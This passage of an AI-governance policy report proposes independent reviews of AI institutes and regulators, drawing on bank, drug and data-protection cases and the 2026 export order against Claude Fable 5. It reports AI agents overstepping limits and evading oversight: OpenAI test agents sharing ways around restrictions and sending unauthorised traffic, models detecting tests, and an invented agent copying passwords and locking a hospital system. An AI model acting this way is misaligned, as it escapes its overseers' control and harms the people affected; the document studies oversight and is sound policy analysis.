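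The danger is also hard to see from outside. Küsters reports that OpenAI had discovered before the break-in that its test agents were sharing ways around their restrictions, and had tried to stop the practice. An overseer who knew this could have asked whether the fix had worked. Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones.

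The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report and the US FRONTIER bill deal with companies' internal use of unreleased models, but both came after the break-in. AI overseers therefore have a better excuse than the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had over London Capital and Finance, because the FCA had authorised that firm and could have acted on its unregulated business.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

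A month earlier, the US government had moved much faster against a released model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter restricting both models.

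The government did not publish the letter, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, describes its terms. Anthropic needed an export licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. The government based the letter on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.

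Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement |
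| 26 June | A second letter lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports instead that the researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including two from rival companies, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same code. It added that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testers, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

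Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control office, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his office had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by several departments and said the law did not require one.

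The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic for not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

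Supporters of the order can point to its results. Within 18 days Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. Mayer Brown also accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the models' reported hacking abilities.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some suspected a connection to the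 Defense Department's February decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic itself supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

Judging from public information, the order looks at least partly misplaced. It was based on nationality, though a way around Fable 5's safeguards would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was already limited to selected users. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. An emergency order can still be reasonable if it is brief and the danger might be serious, and this one lasted less than three weeks. Only the government and a few companies have seen the evidence needed to judge whether the danger was serious.

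### Who examined the order

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick, asking for answers by 26 June. Their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same abilities, when officials had first raised the concern with Anthropic, and whether they had given the company a chance to fix it. A good ex post review would start with the same questions.

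On 3 August five Democratic senators were still asking which officials made such decisions and by what standards. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that the government could not be passive. The senators objected both to how the government had intervened against Anthropic and to the lack of a dependable process for cases like OpenAI's. The Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office could examine both issues, but neither appears to have announced a review of the order.

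Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. As a result, no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

The order may also have made other companies more willing to accept informal requests. On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, after the controls had ended, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework. A company that complies with an informal request has no formal order to challenge in court, and an inspector general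 might find few records to review.

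## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine reviews of public bodies that acted late, wrongly or not at all. The time given for each review runs from the collapse, withdrawal or disputed decision to the reviewers' findings.

| Case | What started the review | Reviewer | Access to confidential records | Time to findings | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Legal duty after a large loss | Federal Reserve's inspector general | Internal files, interviews | 6 months | Seven recommendations accepted |
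| London Capital & Finance | Treasury order, after pressure from MPs | Former judge | Internal documents, voluntary interviews | 22 months | Apology, executives' bonuses withdrawn, new staff instructions |
| Axiom Ince | Decision by the Legal Services Board | Outside law firm | Internal files and emails | 13 months | Binding directions |
| WhatsApp | Objections to a draft decision | Other EU data protection authorities | The draft decision | Before the final decision | Fine of €225 million instead of €50 million at most |
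| Afghan data leak | The leak became public | Commons committee | None, and the regulator had kept no notes | 22 months, to a hearing | None |
| Aduhelm | Public controversy | Health department's inspector general | FDA files on 24 drugs | 43 months, to the second audit | One recommendation carried out, one refused |
| Mediator | Minister's order | Three government inspectors | Files covering 40 years | 13 months | New agency |
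| AISI's own test | AISI's decision | AISI itself | Complete | 9 days | Tighter test rules planned |
| Order against Claude Fable 5 | Complaints about the order | Members of Congress, by letter | None | No findings | None |

The law required only two of these reviews, one after the bank failure and one when the Irish regulator and its EU counterparts could not agree. In the other cases, somebody first had to decide that the regulator deserved scrutiny, and that decision could take longer than the review. The French inspectors finished their review in six weeks but started it a year after Mediator left the market.

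### Reviews that begin with harm

Most of the reviews followed a loss of money, health or privacy, which limited what the reviewers could find. Suppose an overseer handles 100 warnings in a year, of which five are real.

| | Real warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer intervenes | 4 | 10 |
| Overseer does nothing | 1 | 85 |

The overseer misses one danger and wrongly stops 10 harmless activities. Only the missed danger ends in disaster, so a review triggered by harm covers just one of the 11 errors. The reviewers correctly report that staff had a real warning on file and did nothing, and they recommend acting sooner.

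Suppose the overseer follows this advice, and the next year it catches all five real dangers but wrongly stops 20 harmless activities. It now makes 20 errors instead of 11, but there is no disaster, so there is no review. The overseer caught one more danger and made 10 more wrongful stops, so the change would still be worthwhile if a missed danger does more than 10 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Reviewers who opened only the one file could not make that comparison.

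Public sympathy narrows the selection further. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the investigations that governments, mainly the British government, order after scandals and disasters. One study suggests that ministers are more likely to order an inquiry when people can relate to the victims, the failings are visible and someone's behaviour looks blameworthy. A small firm that a regulator closed by mistake seldom meets those conditions.

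The order against Claude Fable 5 is a counterexample, because members of Congress questioned it within six days. Anthropic was large enough for its complaint to be heard, and its customers noticed at once. Excessive intervention can therefore attract scrutiny if it affects a prominent company, although in this case the scrutiny produced no findings. Researchers found the "drug lag" another way, by comparing American approvals with British ones. Even a broad audit can miss mistaken rejections. The health department's inspector general counted all 278 accelerated approvals, including many that had caused no scandal, but none of the applications that the FDA had turned down.

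### Warnings without decisions

In most of the older cases, including Silicon Valley Bank and Mediator, the regulator had the information and did not act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of Credit Suisse. The Swiss supervisor had raised concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

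Information the regulator held often did not reach the person deciding. At the FCA and the solicitors' regulator, for example, different teams each held part of it. The cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster if there is a record of an ignored warning. If nobody had warned the FCA about LCF, there might never have been a Gloster report.

OpenAI's incidents of 2026 are the clearest counterexample, because no overseer discovered them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. To intervene earlier, a government would have needed a way to get the information, not just faster decisions. AISI's own test is closer to the older pattern, because AISI already had the information it needed to tighten its safeguards.

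### Reviewers who cannot give orders

A reviewer may lack the power to compel evidence, the power to order changes, or both. Gloster had neither, yet nobody refused her an interview. A refusal would have looked bad in a public report, so the prospect of publicity probably made up in part for her lack of power to compel evidence.

Publicity matters more once the report is out. One study in the review by Goodwin and colleagues found inquiries effective at making officials explain themselves but weak at enforcement. Governments in Britain don't have to act on an inquiry's recommendations, and no formal procedure checks whether they have carried out even the ones they accepted. The families and campaigners who wanted the inquiry often have to keep up the pressure themselves.

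Some changes need little publicity. The FDA, for example, agreed to keep better records but refused to limit its discretion. Reviewers without formal powers can probably get changes like better record-keeping quietly, but need public or political pressure for changes that require a regulator to spend more money or give up some of its discretion.

Neither public scrutiny of a regulator nor the power to give it orders guarantees that it will intervene when it should. The Information Commissioner faced MPs in public and still did not investigate the Afghan leak, and nobody can yet show that the Legal Services Board's binding orders help the solicitors' regulator to catch fraud sooner.

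### Who chooses the reviewer

The public will probably distrust a reviewer chosen by an interested party, whatever the reviewer finds. Senators objected to Starling months before the firm published any findings, because of its ties to the official who designed the 2019 rule. British ministers face a similar objection. The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*, summarising a July 2026 study by the law professor Andrew Williams, points out that ministers alone decide whether to hold an inquiry, even into bodies they are responsible for.

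In two cases in the table, reviewers reached conclusions unwelcome to whoever had chosen them, which contradicts the strong version of this claim. The FCA appointed Gloster and hosted her inbox, yet Parliament used her findings against the FCA. The French inspectors worked for a government whose ministers they criticised, and the country's highest administrative court later relied on their account. Starling criticised the Federal Reserve's supervisors but cleared the loosening of the rules, which Bowman had voted for.

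An experiment in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *If They Get It Right* (2006) supports the idea that the findings matter. He recruited 474 UK citizens online and had them read about a fictional drug scandal modelled on Opren, an arthritis drug that left the British market in 1982 after 83 deaths. Some participants then read a verdict that cleared the health department, while others read one that found its drug agency had failed to act for nearly a year after an American warning. In each group, half read the verdict as the conclusion of a judge's inquiry and half read the same words as a politician's speech.

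The judge's verdict changed people's views of who was responsible no more than the politician's did, contrary to what Sulitzeanu-Kenan had expected. Participants' trust in the inquiry depended on whether they found its conclusions acceptable. This suggests that an independent reviewer who clears a regulator may convince few people who already think the regulator is guilty. The study used one invented story and measured opinions right after people read it, so it can't show how they would react to a long report with evidence they could check.

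### What hindsight does to reviewers

Reviewers know the outcome, which can distort their view of what officials should have foreseen. Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975, in a paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the four.

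In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, the probability they gave to a British victory rose from 33.8 to 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average increase was still 9.2 points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". A reviewer could make the same mistake when deciding which of 200,000 phone calls the FCA should have noticed.

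Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording with slides about a city deciding whether to pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch a drawbridge in winter. A blockage there could cause a flood costing $1 million, so the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

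| Group | What participants knew | Share who thought the city should pay, or should have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No flood had happened | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Hindsight | A flood had happened | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Hindsight with a warning | A flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Most participants who knew about the flood condemned a choice that three quarters of the foresight group had made. The judge's warning made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that students deciding alone differ from a jury. The foresight group also took part in a planning meeting and the others in a trial, and a trial may itself encourage people to look for someone to blame.

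Attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17.

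Experience does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study in which professional judges who knew the outcome were more likely to find negligence. People also tend to rate a decision as worse when it turns out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with 692 participants who judged medical decisions.

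The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and none of these participants had anything like Gloster's 45,000 documents. Dated records may help a reviewer resist it. The French judges in the Mediator case refused to date the state's liability from 1995, although they knew how many people had since fallen ill. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether officials disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Otherwise officials may behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients.

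### Avoiding blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that policymakers care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters are more likely to notice and act on a loss than a gain. Sulitzeanu-Kenan distinguishes attempts to avoid blame before anything goes wrong from attempts to deflect it afterwards.

Before a failure, regulators tend to err in whichever direction people punish less. Waiting felt safer to both FDA reviewers and Federal Reserve examiners, but it made drug regulation too strict and bank supervision too weak. Reviews after a failure can change which choice seems safer. Goodwin and colleagues cite research that found British social workers became more defensive after repeated inquiries into killings by people with mental health problems, partly to avoid being the subject of the next inquiry. Some solicitors now complain that their own regulator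 has reacted similarly. Routine targets can distort conduct too, as the bunching of FDA approvals just before deadlines suggests.

After a failure, a minister can use an inquiry to take an issue out of politics, gain time or hold off other investigations. The LCF case fits part of this account, since the Treasury delayed its review of the bond rules while it waited for Gloster. But an inquiry is an unreliable way to escape blame, because televised hearings keep a scandal in the news and the minister cannot control the conclusions. Sulitzeanu-Kenan also found that people did not hold a fictional minister less responsible after the minister appointed a judge to investigate.

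### Whether reviews change regulators

Regulators often accept recommendations, as the Federal Reserve's Board and the FCA did. But counting accepted recommendations or completed steps does not measure performance, and the follow-up to Axiom Ince had the same weakness.

Earlier reviews had identified the central weakness at each of the FCA, the French drug agency and the American bank supervisors. Goodwin and colleagues report the same repetition in the literature on inquiries. One explanation is that organisations cannot or will not make the changes. Another is that reviewers write recommendations without asking whether front-line staff have the capacity to carry them out.

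British assessments of public inquiries are negative. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) concludes that inquiries are getting longer and more expensive, while governments and public bodies too often fail to make the recommended changes. The Nuffield Foundation's summary describes inquiries as "costing significantly more than merited by the benefits they deliver". According to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries under scrutiny*, a parliamentary committee wants a formal process to monitor whether governments carry out recommendations, because failing to do so risks further disasters.

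The evidence is weaker than these verdicts suggest. Much of the research relies on the inquiries' own reports, and Goodwin and colleagues conclude that nobody yet thoroughly understands how inquiries lead to change. The repeated failures are also a biased sample, because a regulator that fixed its problem after the first review had no second scandal for anyone to write about. A convincing test would compare how quickly regulators handled similar warnings before and after a review, ideally alongside regulators that had not had one.

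## A review system for AI institutes and AI regulators

Governments are still writing their laws on AI oversight, so they can include a review system before the first serious failure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would start only after 18 months, which is enough time to appoint a reviewer.

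Most published proposals are for checking AI companies rather than the bodies that oversee them. This design is therefore mostly inferred from the older cases, and ideas that came from others are credited.

### How AI differs from banks and drugs

Few companies build frontier AI, so an AI overseer may deal with only half a dozen leading developers. The FDA's auditors could look for patterns in 278 drug approvals, but averages across so few developers mean little. But a reviewer has time to read every important file. Readers of a published report will probably guess which company it concerns, even if the reviewer leaves out the name.

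Much of the evidence is secret, because companies want to keep it from competitors and because describing how someone got round a model's safeguards would help others do the same. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who audits companies in nine high-risk fields, including aviation. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where there were few companies, the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and claims were expensive to check. Frontier AI meets all four conditions. The comparison shows that governments tend to use public auditors under these conditions, not that public auditors do the job better. The same conditions apply to a review of the overseer, whose files contain the companies' secrets.

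Models also improve quickly. The EU's AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, and the Commission has until August 2028 to review the office. At the rate AISI measured in May 2026, the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would become about 28 times longer over those two years. A finding in 2028 that the office was slow in 2026 would concern models that nobody uses any more.

Some harm from AI may be impossible to undo. Deposit insurance can repay customers when a bank fails, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An overseer that waits for proof may act too late, so a reviewer should accept that some reasonable alarms will turn out to be false.

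Institutes such as AISI also depend on companies' goodwill, which a clumsy review could damage.

### What to expect of an institute and of a regulator

An institute that has no power to give companies orders can still warn someone who does. A reviewer should judge an institute on its warnings and a regulator on its actions.

| | AI institute without powers | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did it warn someone who could act? | Did it take a step strong enough to address the danger? |
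| Response lag starts | When its staff had a result worth reporting | When it had enough information and power to act |
| Response lag ends | When that person receives a clear written warning | When the step takes effect |
| Misplaced effort | Testing for the wrong abilities | Restricting the wrong firm, or using the wrong measure |

The institute's warning should state what the institute found, how likely it thinks serious harm is, and what the recipient could do about it. A brief mention deep in a technical report does not count as a warning. The minister's own response lag begins when the minister receives a warning that meets this standard.

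In many AI incidents, nobody will have had the power to act. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 632 incidents, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. The figure of 506 depends partly on counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap rather than a technical one. For AI agents, the missing element was usually technical.

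An overseer is not at fault for failing to use a power it lacks, but it is at fault if it knew of the gap and didn't tell the legislature. A reviewer also has no standard to judge an overseer by when the law doesn't say what the overseer must do. California and New York require companies to report serious incidents to a state office, but Perez points out that neither law specifies what the office should do with the reports. Legislators could fix this by requiring the office to pass each serious report to a named federal official within a day.

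### What starts a review

An overseer or minister who can decide whether to hold a review has an interest in not holding one. The law should therefore specify what triggers a review, as American law does for costly bank failures. A dollar threshold would suit AI badly, though. The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming because of what the agents could do, regardless of what it cost. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a similar problem with reporting rules that governments have borrowed from other fields. Under these rules, even a serious AI incident may not have to be reported if it involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

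The FRONTIER bill has a better list of incidents. According to the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things: theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Three of the four can happen without harming anyone, so the list covers near misses.

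The bill uses this list to make companies report incidents to the regulator. If companies had to send the same reports to the reviewer, the list could also trigger reviews of the regulator. Perez criticises AI laws that let regulated companies judge whether they have crossed the threshold for intervention. An overseer that decided whether its own conduct deserved a review would have the same conflict of interest.

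Most incident reports should lead only to a check, lasting at most ten days, on whether the overseer had received an earlier warning about the same model or company. If it had, a full review should follow. American bank law treats smaller losses similarly.

Incidents reveal only the mistakes that led to trouble, so each year the reviewer should also check a random sample of the warnings that the overseer closed without action. Suppose the overseer closes 200 warnings a year this way and handles six of them badly. A sample of 30 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 60 has an 89 per cent chance. Some AI overseers will receive so few warnings that the reviewer can read them all.

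The sample should also include decisions to act, or officials will learn to suspend models just to be safe. Reviews can also be one-sided in the other direction. The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Trahan's office, which summarises an earlier and broader bill, lists a Government Accountability Office report on regulatory impediments to AI innovation. An auditor with that task would look for excessive rules but have no reason to look for dangers that officials had ignored.

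A yearly assessment should cover matters that reviews of individual files would miss, such as whether the overseer has enough technical staff and is testing for the right abilities. Australia's five-year interval for assessing its financial regulators is much too long for AI.

### What officials write down at the time

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records from the time and independent verification. Reviewers of regulators need both too. The Information Commissioner's Office had kept no notes, so MPs could learn little about why it did not investigate the Afghan leak.

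Officials should write a one-page record within two days of every serious warning. It should give the warning's date and source, their estimate of how likely harm is, the options and powers they had, what they decided and why, who made the decision, and when they will review it. Naming one person avoids Bovens's problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

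If an official recorded a 10 per cent chance of serious harm in March, a reviewer cannot fairly claim in June that the disaster was obvious, and the official cannot claim that nobody saw any risk. After several years, the reviewer can compare the estimates with events. If serious harm followed about one in ten of the 10 per cent warnings on which nobody acted, the staff were judging the odds well despite those harms.

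Informal requests need a record too. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that Congress will pass a law in time. As a stopgap, he proposes that the White House phone a company and tell it to let outside evaluators investigate. He calls this situation objectionable but thinks it may be the only option. Companies already receive such requests, and Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest to comply with one. An official who makes such a request should send the company a written copy the same day, so that a reviewer can examine it.

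Companies hold some of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that they keep logs of what an agent did, documents about the system, and information about the tools it used. A US bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and activity data when the government orders it to stop the model. Perez found no other proposal that would require this. In the EU, a company must investigate a serious incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically require it to report the result. The AI Office should ask for the result anyway, because otherwise it could truthfully tell a reviewer that it never learned the cause.

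A short record takes little time, though small bodies may object to the burden. If each one-page record takes half an hour, 200 warnings a year take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time. The reviewer can also draw its sample during the yearly assessment, so that staff deal with only one visit.

### Who does the reviewing

No single type of reviewer combines independence, technical knowledge and the right to see secrets, so several would have to share the work.

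| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general or audit office | Legal right to see files | Little knowledge of AI | Leads the review |
| Legislative committee with security clearance | Can question ministers in public and see secret findings | Little time, party interests | Receives the full report |
| Foreign AI institutes | Understand the tests | Owe loyalty to another government | Lend experts |
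| Private evaluators | Strong technical skill | Depend on companies for access | Answer specific technical questions |
| Super-regulator | Can order changes | Would have very few AI overseers to supervise | None for now |

The lead reviewer should have no part in regulating AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes this separation in American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates major accidents, with full access to flight logs and the power to interview staff, but leaves any subsequent rulemaking to the Federal Aviation Administration. For AI companies, the paper proposes a single agency that would both investigate incidents and order security improvements, which would be faster. But that agency would have to investigate itself if it were slow to act, so a separate body should review it.

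Leicht prefers private evaluators for investigating companies, because the government lacks the staff and the companies already trust the evaluators. He complains that when a developer invited evaluators in after an incident, they got only six days. He also warns that familiarity with the companies could make evaluators reluctant to criticise them, and that the government would have to oversee the evaluators. There are still so few of these organisations that an overseer would probably hire the same ones a reviewer would want to consult, so they should not lead a review of the overseer.

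In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) asks Congress to set up a bipartisan commission that would include AI developers and make its first report in six months. A commission like this suits the broad question of what the government's role should be. It would be a poor choice for reviewing particular decisions, because developers would be judging whether the regulator had been too strict with them.

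Warning reviewers about hindsight may achieve little, as Kamin and Rachlinski found, so hiding the outcome would probably work better. Experts at foreign institutes could read the overseer's file up to the day of the decision, with names changed, alongside files from similar cases that ended harmlessly. They would then write down what they would have done. Anyone who recognised the case would have to drop out, which could leave few reviewers in such a small field.

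The most serious danger is political capture. A government could use a review to punish an overseer that had annoyed it, or to clear one that had done as it was told. The law can make this harder by fixing the triggers for a review, requiring a random sample, and letting the legislature set the reviewer's budget, as Parliament does for the National Audit Office. These rules help less when one party controls both the government and the legislature, so opposition members of the committee should see the full report at the same time as ministers.

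### Deadlines and publication

An investigation as long as Gloster's would be too slow to matter, because companies would have replaced the model in question several times before it ended. The reviewer should therefore publish a chronology of the warnings the overseer received, the powers it had and the steps it took within 30 days, and a judgement within 90 days. French inspectors spent six weeks on Mediator, which suggests that this is feasible. The overseer's reply also needs a deadline, because in the Pepaxto case the only step without one took the longest.

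The public version of the report should contain the dates, the response lag and the reasons for each finding. Details that would help someone misuse a model would go in a secret annex for the committee. A company could ask the reviewer to remove trade secrets but could not block a finding, and the report would include the number of passages the reviewer removed.

Companies may still share less with an institute if outsiders can read its files. To reassure them, the reviewer could read their material only at the institute's offices, take no copies, and make findings only about the institute. These steps may not be enough for AISI and CAISI. Only a legal right to test models, which British MPs have proposed, would fully solve the problem.

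Companies could also benefit, because the reviewer would examine excessive interventions too. LawAI, a legal research organisation, took no view on whether the export controls on Claude Fable 5 were wise, but it said the government had created a serious problem by improvising them with "no due process for the affected company". A review system would have let Anthropic have that complaint heard by an independent body within weeks.

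### What follows a finding

The overseer should have 30 days to accept each recommendation or explain in public why it refuses. If a finding concerns missing powers or money, the responsible minister should have to respond instead. After a year, the reviewer should draw a new sample and compare its response lags with those in the first, rather than counting completed steps as the follow-up to Axiom Ince did.

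Officials should not lose their jobs over a reasonable decision that turned out badly, or they will hide near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes two Indian efforts to apply this idea to companies. The national AI incident database separates reporting from penalties, and a proposal for the financial sector recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage prompt reports.

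But leniency can go too far. The same study found that 19 of the 27 incident-reporting rules it examined state no consequence for failing to report. Honest misjudgements should go unpunished, but hiding a warning or failing to record one should carry a penalty.

Compulsory review also strengthens the case for statutory immunity, because a reviewer with access to the files would check the regulator's account even if no court did. Victims would still need a way to get compensation, either through a claim against the company or from a public fund.

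### Checking the thresholds

A threshold can cover the wrong models for years even if officials make no bad decisions about individual models. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ training calculations, and the FRONTIER bill's is 10²⁶.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways, drawn from earlier research, to build a highly capable model below such a threshold. A developer can adapt a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use more computing power each time the model runs. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally require 10²⁶ training calculations might require only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or tries each problem many times, which would put the model below both thresholds.

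A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so many models soon reach a level that only the best once did. The EU can change its threshold, but the law sets no automatic formula for updating it. Companies also report their own compute figures, and no government can independently check them.

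Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some who would keep them if they are well designed, others who consider them poor measures of risk, and others who would combine them with more direct measures of danger, such as test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computing power used in a model's first stage of training as an example of a measure that stopped working well, because later training and computing power at the time of use have become more important.

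A reviewer can measure how often a threshold is wrong without settling that debate. Each year the reviewer would test a sample of models from both sides of the threshold for the abilities the law is meant to control. Suppose it tested 40 models and found the following.

| | Dangerous in tests | Not dangerous in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 4 |
| Below the threshold | 3 | 25 |

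The threshold misses three of the 11 dangerous models and imposes duties on four harmless ones. If the overseer had promised to propose a change whenever the threshold missed more than one in ten dangerous models, its response lag would be the time from these results to its proposal. Under the July version of the FRONTIER bill, the regulator could raise the threshold to exempt some of the four harmless models, but only Congress could lower it to cover the three dangerous ones.

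The tests will sometimes be wrong, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. But many small models are free to download, so an institute could test those without any company's permission.

### An invented incident

Suppose a country has an AI institute, which tests models by agreement, and an AI regulator, which can suspend them. The regulator has promised to decide on any serious warning within 14 days of having the facts. Alder, an invented company, sells an AI agent that does office work. Training the agent took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

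| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | A customer tells the regulator that Alder's agent used a colleague's password. Alder blames a software fault, and the regulator closes the file. |
| 2 March | In 2 of 50 test runs at the institute, the agent copies passwords out of a sealed system. Staff estimate a 10 per cent chance of serious harm within three months. |
| 3 March | The institute sends the regulator a written warning. |
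| 16 March | Alder gives the regulator logs of two similar cases at its customers. |
| 23 March | The regulator bans new releases of all models above 10²⁶ calculations for 30 days. |
| 20 April | Alder's agent uses copied passwords and locks a hospital's booking system for two days. |
| 27 April | The regulator suspends the agent. |

Alder reports the incident to the regulator and the reviewer on 21 April. The reviewer finds the institute's warning in the regulator's log and opens a full review on 24 April. It publishes the chronology on 24 May and its findings on 23 July.

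The review finds no fault with the institute, which, one day after getting the result, warned a body that could act. The harm does not prove that the 10 per cent estimate was too low, since an event with those odds should happen one time in ten.

The regulator acted late, but the parties disagree about how late. The hospital counts from the January complaint, which gives a lag of 105 days, and the regulator counts from the hospital incident, which gives seven. The reviewer sends disguised files to nine experts at foreign institutes. Only one would have pursued the January complaint, but seven would have suspended the agent on the evidence available on 16 March. Counting from that date gives a lag of 42 days, 28 more than the regulator had promised. If the regulator had kept its promise, it would have suspended the agent by 30 March, three weeks before the agent locked the hospital's system.

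The ban of 23 March was misplaced. It held up three companies whose models had shown no such behaviour, and it did not affect Alder's agent, which was below the threshold and already on sale. It also added to the delay, because staff spent the following weeks answering those companies' objections. The regulator replies that a broad ban was the safest choice in a hurry. But its log shows that officials considered suspending only Alder's agent and rejected the idea because they expected Alder to sue.

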